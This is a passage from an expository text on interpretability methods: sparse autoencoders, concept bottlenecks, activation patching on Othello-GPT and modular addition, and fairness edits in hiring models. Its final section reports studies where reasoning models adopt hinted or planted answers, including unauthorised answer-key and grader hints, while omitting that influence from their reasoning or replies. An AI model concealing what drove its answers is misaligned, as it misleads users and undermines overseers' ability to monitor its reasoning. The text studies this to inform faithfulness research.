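z = relu(W₁(h − c) + b)

ĥ = W₂z + c

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a weighted sum of directions. The list z is much longer than h. With an expansion factor of 64, which is a common order of magnitude, the bank's 200 hidden units would give 12,800 features. Training minimises

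‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second term is a penalty on the sum of the sizes of the feature values, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every applicant, and none of them would need to mean anything in particular.

The penalty also distorts the readings. If a feature's true value is 1, its direction has length 1, and λ is 0.2, the total (1 − z)² + 0.2z is lowest at z = 0.9, so the reading is 10% too low. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values in z, setting the rest to zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this variant to a network trained on recordings of brain activity.

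The features are identified only by number. To label one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages in which the feature is most active, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. In one common test of the description, called fuzzing, a language model receives the description and a set of passages with some words marked. It must identify the passages in which the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The more accurately it does this, the higher the description's interpretability score.

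A high score means the label correctly predicts when the feature is active, but the network could still be using the feature as a sign of something else.

### What reconstruction error leaves out

The reconstruction error counts every part of the activation equally, while the network may depend heavily on a small part. Kůr and colleagues prove a bound on the damage:

error in the output ≤ L × reconstruction error

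The rest of the network can magnify a change in the hidden layer by at most a factor of L. In the bank's first, tiny network, the score is A − 0.8 × B + 0.5, so L is about 1.28. An error of 0.3 in the refused applicant's activation of (2.0, 3.5) could shift her score by up to 0.38, which is enough to turn her refusal, at −0.3, into an approval. In a deep network, L may be far larger.

A direct check is to put the rebuilt activation into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become. Researchers often compare this drop with the drop from setting the whole layer to zero. The comparison can make a reconstruction look good, because a network predicts very badly with a layer set to zero.

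The bound is also the best theoretical argument for the method, because a perfect reconstruction guarantees that the features contain everything the output depends on. But it doesn't guarantee that they are the network's own features. For example, one could rebuild A and B exactly from their sum and difference, even though the network computes neither the sum nor the difference. Shi and colleagues note a related failure, in which an autoencoder scores well but splits one of the network's features into several.

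### How sparse autoencoders have fared in tests

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For one kind of copy, they drew every weight at random but kept the overall scale of each layer. For another, they also kept the trained word vectors. They also tested the models as they were before training began. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers for every word, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

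A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and fuzzing tested the labels. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings. These scores alone could not show whether the autoencoder had been applied to a trained language model or a random one.

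One possible explanation is that the text itself is sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, so word vectors already combine a few features from a long list. If h = Dz, where D contains the feature directions and z the feature values, multiplying by a random weight matrix R gives Rh = (RD)z. The feature values stay the same and only the directions change, so an autoencoder can still find the features. Heap and colleagues show in small simulations that random networks may also increase this sparseness, but they leave open which explanation is right for language models.

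Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks, and some of their evidence suggests that they do learn something. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that they represented something more abstract than a single word. In the random models, features stayed tied to one word or a few in every layer. The standard scores did not reflect this difference. The gap between trained and random models was also clearer in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a difference. In the first, from 2023, interpretability scores separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. In the second, from 2024, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Chess concepts such as a knight fork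 are not tied to one rare word, so a random network does not represent them by default.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) kept the language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead, restricting either its feature directions or its patterns of activity to random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a few features had to identify a property, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited features to change the model's output. The last result is the most damaging because a successful edit is usually what persuades people that a feature is real.

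Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of four leading autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. On simpler artificial data, Heap and colleagues had found nearly perfect recovery when λ was in the right range and the autoencoder had enough features. They could identify that range only because they knew the true features, so researchers cannot choose λ this way for a real network, whose true features are unknown.

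Researchers can test whether sparse autoencoders are useful without settling which features are real. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared how well sparse autoencoders and plain probes detect named properties in a model's activations. A researcher who already has examples from Riverside can train a plain probe quickly, so an autoencoder has to offer something extra. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the study as evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise.

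Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that the main purpose is to find properties nobody has named yet. An autoencoder might include among its features a shortcut that nobody had thought of, which probes and TCAV would both miss. A false lead wastes some time but does no lasting harm, as long as someone tests it. *The Dead Salmons* likewise exempts exploratory work from the statistical tests it calls for. Shi and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that, despite the failures, recovered features do support useful detection and intervention in particular settings. In 2025, the company Goodfire described putting probes built on sparse autoencoder features into production with the online retailer Rakuten to find personal information in text.

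These replies are reasonable for a search tool. They don't help a bank that wants to tell an applicant that a specific feature was the reason for a refusal, because autoencoders with random directions and models that have learned nothing can also get high interpretability scores.

### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should avoid such difficulties in high-stakes decisions by using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. The pneumonia model with its 46 readable curves supports her argument, since it was almost as accurate as the old neural networks. But its inputs, such as age and asthma, already meant something to a doctor. A curve for each pixel or word would be of little use, so readable models for images and text need other units.

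A concept bottleneck model supplies them by forcing the network to go through named concepts on the way to its answer:

input → concept values → output

The bank might choose the concepts "settled", "steady income" and "heavy debts". Staff label past applicants for each one, and training jointly minimises the error in the concept values and the error in the repayment prediction. If the last step is a weighted sum, the applicant can see that "settled" was 0.2 and how much this lowered her score. An employee who knows this value is wrong can change it to 0.9 and see the new result. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a design intrinsically interpretable only if its readable parts are steps in the computation, so that changing them changes the output.

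The bottleneck reduces accuracy because it discards whatever the chosen concepts don't cover. Hybrid designs recover some of that accuracy by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed hidden values that also feeds into the output. The developers then have to discourage the model from sending everything through this channel. In one language model of this kind, a second network is trained to predict the concepts from the side channel, and the model is penalised when those predictions are accurate. The concepts still don't explain whatever share of the output comes from the unnamed values.

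Unnamed information can also leak through the concepts. Suppose "settled" is a number between 0 and 1, and people from Riverside are slightly worse at repaying. Training could make the value 0.81 for a settled person from Riverside and 0.84 for a settled person from elsewhere. Both look like "yes" to a reader, and the difference barely affects how well the values match the labels of past applicants, but the last step can use it to give people from Riverside lower scores. A strict yes-or-no value prevents this within a single concept. The bank could check for leakage by testing whether a probe predicts the district better from the concept values than from the staff's own labels. Some designs give each concept a list of numbers, which Kůr and colleagues note can retain predictive information beyond the single value for the concept's presence.

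The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs. No fixed vocabulary of concepts existed for general text, so they extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. They inserted a layer between the main network and the final step that scores possible words. This layer adds together named concepts and a remainder, so the score for each word is exactly the sum of their contributions.

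A program assigned the concept labels, so they can be wrong even though the concepts' contributions add up exactly. An ordinary large network still detects which concepts are present, and users again need attribution to trace a concept back to the words that activated it. Steerling has an advantage here because it was trained to restore hidden words, so removing a word gives it a kind of input it has seen before.

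Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount, which did not grow when they increased computing power a thousandfold. By their measures, larger models were also easier to interpret, predicting the concepts more accurately and using them for more of each answer. The layer takes up 4% of the parameters. The researchers expect that share to fall below 1% in the largest models, but nobody has yet built a model of that size with such a layer.

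On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of readability alone. The comparison between models with and without the concept layer isolates that effect better, but only for how well the models predict text. A bank would have to measure separately how many more applicants a readable model misjudges.

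## Intervention studies, which change hidden layers and watch the output

Researchers test whether a network uses the information that a probe reads from a hidden layer by pausing the calculation at that layer, changing some of the activations, and running the later layers on the result. This requires access to the network's internals, which software now makes convenient for models with public weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a library that lets researchers record, modify, remove or replace activations while a language model runs.

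### Deleting, adding and swapping

In the bank's first network, the refused applicant had the hidden activation (A, B) = (2.0, 3.5) and a score of A − 0.8 × B + 0.5 = −0.3. A researcher suspects that B encodes how long people have lived at their address. She can change B in three ways. The same formulas work in a larger hidden layer h for any direction u of length 1, where h · u is the reading along u.

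- Deleting: h′ = h − (h · u − m)u, where m is zero or a neutral value such as the average reading.
- Adding: h′ = h + αu, where α sets the size of the push.
- Swapping: h′ = h + (k · u − h · u)u, where k is the hidden activation for another input.

Researchers call these operations ablation, steering and activation patching.

If she deletes B by setting it to zero, the score rises to 2.5, so the network clearly uses B. But zero isn't neutral here, because it is the value for someone with the same repayments who has lived at her address for five and a half years or more. Setting B to the average customer's value of 2.5 raises the score only to 0.5. An unchanged score would have suggested that the network doesn't need B, unless another unit held a copy.

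Adding 1 to B lowers the score to −1.1, and subtracting 1 raises it to 0.5. These results show how strongly and in which direction the last step responds to B, but not whether B varies among real applicants, because a network can respond to a change that no application form would produce.

For the swap, she uses the second applicant, who has spent three years at her address and has the hidden activation (1.2, 2.5). Putting the second applicant's B into the first woman's calculation gives (2.0, 2.5) and a score of 0.5, the same score the first woman would get with three years at her address. This is good evidence for the hypothesis about B, which predicted that score. In the rival bank's network, both women have the activation (4.6, 1.4), so swapping either unit changes nothing. The swap therefore distinguishes two networks that give identical attributions and counterfactuals for recent movers.

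### A board reconstructed from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" to predict a legal next move. They gave it no board or rules, and encoded the 60 playable squares as 60 unrelated words.

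After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games.

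The researchers then trained probes that used the hidden layers to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the error rate in the best layer for a linear probe and a probe with its own hidden layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
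| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The more powerful probe hardly gained anything on the random network, so its power alone can't explain its success on the trained ones. The gap between the trained and random networks is also far larger than the gap between trained and random copies of BERT on film reviews.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues picked one disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the hidden activations step by step until the probe read it as black. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers because, when they edited only one, the next layer often restored the original disc from unedited information about the earlier moves. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the model's top ten and counted the illegal moves among them and the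 legal ones missing.

Over 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because no game in the training data led to such a board. The model must have been calculating its predictions from something that closely tracked the squares.

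The team used the same edits to make a kind of attribution map. For each square, they changed the encoded disc and recorded how much less likely the predicted move became. For the model trained on random games, the map highlighted exactly the discs that made the move legal. An ordinary attribution method could only have scored the moves in the list, and a player would have found those scores much harder to interpret.

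### Mine and yours

Because linear probes did badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same model to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

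Because the players alternate, a direction that marks "my" discs marks black ones on Black's turn and white ones on White's. A linear probe for black discs would have to reverse that reading on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. The model could predict legal moves without encoding colour separately, since those moves depend only on which discs are the current player's and which are the opponent's.

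A linear representation also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square in every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the step-by-step method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

The earlier edits had therefore worked even though the accompanying description was wrong. At any one move, "E6 is now black" and "E6 is now mine" can describe the same change, so a successful edit doesn't show which description is right. Researchers had to compare Black's turns with White's to find out. In philosophers' terms, the first team had shown that the model used a pattern of activations before anyone had correctly identified the pattern's content.

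The board representation also didn't account for everything the model did. The researchers compared the layer where all 64 squares first became readable with the layer where the correct moves first appeared. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the model may be using a simpler rule then. But edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model runs several methods side by side. If so, an intervention can prove that one method matters without showing that it produced a particular prediction.

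Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding by training seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' hidden features to the board without labelled examples, and strong similarities between the features of different models. These results are better evidence of what the models encode than of what they use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that keeps an internal record of a changing situation. That seems right for Othello, but the rules of the game determine the board completely, and researchers knew exactly what to look for. Researchers studying a credit model have no comparable list of the facts it should track.

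### Addition on a clock face

In the Othello studies, researchers found what the model represented but only parts of how it calculated the moves. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out nearly the whole calculation for a simpler task, modular addition, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. The researchers used 113 in place of 12. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

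The network had learned trigonometry. It placed each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. Then it combined two numbers with identities found in school textbooks:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gave every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

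On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1 o'clock. With k = 1, this right answer gets a score of 1, but the wrong answer, 2 o'clock, still gets 0.87 because the two hours are next to each other on the circle. With k = 5, neighbouring hours are far apart on the circle, so the right answer still gets 1 but the wrong one gets −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The network trained by Nanda and colleagues used five such circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

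The researchers confirmed this account by deleting parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions markedly worse, while removing all the other frequencies cut the error measure by 70%. The error halved when they restricted the hidden layer to the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines for the five circles. When they deleted only those ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. In another test, they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from a formula, and accuracy didn't change.

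These tests are more convincing than a single successful edit because they show both that the parts named in the explanation are enough to do the task and that the network fails without them. Deleting the rest helped, which is particularly good evidence because damaging a network rarely improves it.

The hidden layers also revealed progress during training that the answers did not show. The network memorised its training pairs early, then failed on new pairs for thousands of rounds before suddenly getting nearly all of them right. Researchers call this grokking. The trigonometric method had been forming gradually from about round 1,400 to round 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low and the network appeared to have learned nothing general. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

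### A different method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks with a similar structure on a 59-hour clock and found that some of them learned a different method of adding hours. They named the trigonometric method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

Both methods start by placing the numbers on a circle, so a probe of the first layer would give the same result for both. The Clock then adds the two angles, while the Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, and the network identifies which line the point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

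The Pizza method is weak when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The halfway point of both pairs is the centre, although the pairs have different sums, 8 and 10. The method should therefore be less confident the further apart the two numbers are on the circle. In the formula, each answer's score contains a factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, that the Clock's score lacks.

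Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network without the usual attention mechanism by deleting everything from its number vectors except a single circle. Its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances, as it would under the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. With three circles the network got 91.4% right, since pairs that lie opposite each other on one circle may not do so on another. A standard network with attention reached 100% with three circles, and its results did not depend on distance.

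Modest changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel. So a bank that retrains its model every quarter would have to repeat the investigation each time.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. On their account, each hidden unit responds to a set of nearby answers that includes the right one, and the network combines these sets until only the right one stands out. The theory predicts that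 the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the number of hours, and their experiments with networks of one to four layers confirmed this.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because two networks can follow the same general procedure but carry out its steps differently. Whether they "use the same method" depends on how much detail the description includes.

For a while, networks that multiply on the same kind of clock seemed to have no readable method, because researchers who looked for circles found a jumble of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to looking in the wrong coordinates. On a clock with 7 hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3, ignoring multiples of 7. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by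 exponent, a few clear frequencies appeared. As with black and white in Othello, researchers first failed to find a simple representation mainly because they were looking for the wrong property.

### Language models that screen job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the hidden layers of language models that decide whom to invite for an interview. They used real CVs from information technology and varied only the signals of race and gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

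With a bare prompt, the models treated Black and white candidates, and men and women, almost equally. Then the researchers added details an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models now consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

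The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no to a prompt about Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, and returned when the prompt also required strict selection. The strict-selection test used an older version of Claude because the newer one rejected nearly everybody. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

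Keyword searches and a review by another language model found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. The researchers also looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no mention in the reasoning for those either.

To find directions for race and gender, they ran a separate set of artificial decision scenarios through four open models and averaged the hidden activations for each group. The direction was the difference between two groups' averages, scaled by how much each unit varies. They then set every candidate's reading to the midpoint between the groups, in every layer and for every word, using the deletion formula with m as the midpoint. If the groups' average readings were 4 and 2, every candidate would get 3.

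The gaps shrank to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The models otherwise worked much as before. Their average acceptance rates in the bare setting moved by at most 1.8 points, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. As with the bank's B, zero was not a neutral value, and setting the readings to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

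In the most informative test, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. The colleges were Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mainly white. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The edit largely removed this gap too, although its directions came from different texts with explicit signals. The models therefore seem to combine several cues into a shared internal quantity that affects the decision.

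The removed direction may still not represent race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. A direction that represented "has probably faced disadvantage" would separate the same groups of names and colleges, and removing it would close the same gaps. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test candidates whose level of disadvantage differs from what their race would predict, such as white applicants from poor families.

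Earlier attempts had more modest results. Cook and Kazinnik's edits removed a third of the average racial gap in loan terms. According to Karvonen and Marks, a 2025 edit by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but transferred poorly to prompts with a different layout. The studies differ in their models, tasks and number of edited layers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the hiring study's better result. The hiring study also doesn't show that the edit would work on the commercial models, whose hidden layers the researchers could not access.

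### Effects through an unused path

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that a swap can have the predicted effect through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the bank's network has two more hidden units. One, N, copies the number of children but has zero weight in the score. The other, D, lowers the score by 1 for each unit of activation, but its activation is zero for every real applicant.

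A researcher reads the number of children along the direction that weights N and D equally. The reading is always correct because D never contributes to it. She takes an applicant without children, (0, 0), and swaps in the reading from an applicant with four, (4, 0). The swap spreads the change equally over both units and produces (2, 2). The score falls by 2, and she wrongly concludes that the bank penalises parents. No applicant's score has ever depended on children, and this one fell only because the swap activated D, which had been dormant.

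Makelov and his colleagues found effects of this kind in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, when it recalled facts and when it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They also presented another direction in the same model that held up under closer examination, and did not reject swapping altogether. In the bank's case, the researcher could discover her mistake by swapping N and D separately, since neither swap would change the score.

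Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the examples in GPT-2 to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. The disagreement is partly about what should count as an illusion. The imaginary D is completely dormant and N completely disconnected, but the units of a real network are usually partly dormant and partly disconnected.

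The danger is greatest when researchers search for a direction that changes the output as they predicted, because a dormant path will score as well as a genuine one in that search. Nguyen and Tan used this kind of search. The hiring study is less exposed because it used the difference between two groups' averages, and a unit that never varies has zero weight in that difference. This protects only against units that were constant in the artificial scenarios, but a dormant path would also have had to cancel the existing gaps by just the right amount in several models. The Othello edits were designed to change the probe's reading, without reference to the legal moves, and still produced the right moves.

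### How many explanations fit one network

A more general objection concerns how hidden activations are translated into the steps of a proposed method. Suppose the lender that refuses anyone with a missed payment or a flagged postcode uses a network with a single hidden unit. The unit's activation is 0.1 for people with neither, 0.5 for those with only a missed payment, 0.7 for those with only a flagged postcode and 0.9 for those with both. The network refuses anyone whose activation is above 0.3.

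Suppose a researcher claims that a network keeps separate records of payments and postcodes. She uses a look-up table to translate a hidden value of 0.1 into "no, no" (no payment flag, no postcode flag), 0.5 into "yes, no", and so on. To give a person without flags a flagged postcode, she changes "no, no" to "no, yes" and translates this back into 0.7. The network then refuses the person, as she predicted. Every swap of this kind will succeed, but this doesn't show that the network keeps separate records, because the table separates the two flags. She could have written an equally successful table for many other methods.

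Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2025. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network fits any method if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. They also trained flexible translations for language models with random weights. These models can't do the sentence task with Mary and John, yet the swaps agreed with the proposed method 100% of the time. Hewitt and Liang had found the same weakness in powerful probes, which can learn random tags, and intervening on the network doesn't remove it.

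Researchers usually allow only linear translations, as Geiger and his colleagues do in their search method. This rules out the look-up table, because a linear reading of a single unit can only rise or fall with the activation, and no cut-off separates the people with a missed payment (0.5 and 0.9) from the others (0.1 and 0.7). Sutter's team points out that the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. The mine-and-yours result supports that assumption for one model, but Shi and colleagues' example of two features in one number shows how it can fail. Without the restriction, researchers have no agreed way to decide how complex a translation may be.

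Even with linear translations, several explanations can fit the same network. The lender's hidden unit could be counting flags, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.8, or only recording whether there are any. Both explanations predict every decision, but only the first implies that the network registers a second flag. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched for such cases systematically in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and applied the field's usual criteria. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that a single part could have several interpretations, and that several incompatible methods of computing the function could pass the swapping tests.

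Méloux's team suggests that people who need a single explanation may have to adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test at once. For example, a researcher could require that it predict the effect of changing each unit separately, that it hold for inputs she hadn't used to find it, and that the same procedure fail on a randomised network. These requirements rule out rival explanations but may still leave more than one.

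*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there has to be a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these descriptions is the only true one. The paper proposes that researchers judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This makes sense for the Clock and the Pizza, which can both be instances of a more abstract procedure. It doesn't help when explanations contradict each other. If two explanations disagree about whether the lender's network registers a second flag, only one can be right, and the answer may matter to an applicant who has paid off her arrears.

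How thoroughly people need to rule out other interpretations of a direction depends on what they want to do. An employer who wants to close a gap in interview rates can accept the midpoint edit once it works on new CVs and new prompts, whatever the direction represents. A rejected candidate who alleges that the model recorded her race and that this counted against her also needs evidence against other interpretations, such as class or the prestige of her college.

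## Language models' own explanations compared with their internals

A job candidate rejected by a language model could ask it for its reasons, but the written reasons can omit factors that influenced the decision, as they omitted race and gender in the hiring study. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare the written reasons with the model's behaviour when the prompt is changed, or with its hidden activations.

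### Written reasons are output too

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It passes the text so far through its layers, scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces an explanation such as "I rejected her because she lacks experience" the same way it produces a line of a poem, and no step copies its hidden activations into words. Training does little to make such explanations accurate, because it mostly rewards text that resembles human writing, replies that graders prefer and, in reasoning models, correct final answers.

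An explanation requested after a model has made a decision can't have contributed to that decision. Many models instead write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the input for later steps and can change the answer. But the model computes every token through many layers whose intermediate results aren't written out, and it may settle on an answer before it starts writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

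### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a hint toward a particular answer to the prompt, such as a suggestion from the user or worked examples whose right answer was always (A). If the model changes its answer to the hinted one, the hint probably caused the change, and a reader can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The test needs no access to the hidden layers. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers.

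Turpin tested models made before developers began training models specifically to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, repeated the test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives the result as "well under 20%", which fits many of the study's individual settings but not these averages.

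In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with public weights. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. He classified the reasoning in two ways. For one, he asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the other, he searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the texts without them to a panel of three language models.

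| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
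| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A and added no text that a model could acknowledge. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases by Claude's count and 82.6% by the other method's. The two counts differ most for the professor hint, probably because a model can mention the professor and then give an independent argument for the answer he favours. A reader would then know that the hint was there without learning that it decided the answer.

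With Claude as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his criterion was broader. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. The rates may also be somewhat too low. On a hard question, almost any change to the prompt can change the answer, sometimes to the hinted option by accident. In those cases, reasoning that leaves out the hint is accurate, but the test counts it as unfaithful.

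Somebody who sees only the final reply is less likely to learn that the model used the hint. A rough word search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress mention of it in their replies. However, the reasoning text is also output, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question may not discuss reasons at all.

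### Preferences that arrive in a file

Real systems seldom receive a note giving the answer. A model that helps a loan officer is more likely to read emails and notes about the officer's views. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 5,000 prompts that revealed a person's preferences, for example before a question about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in a file that a software tool had apparently fetched. It was either summarised or left for the model to infer from raw material such as a browser history.

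They counted reasoning as open only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer, since a text can name a preference without admitting to following it. Their main measure is

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states it)

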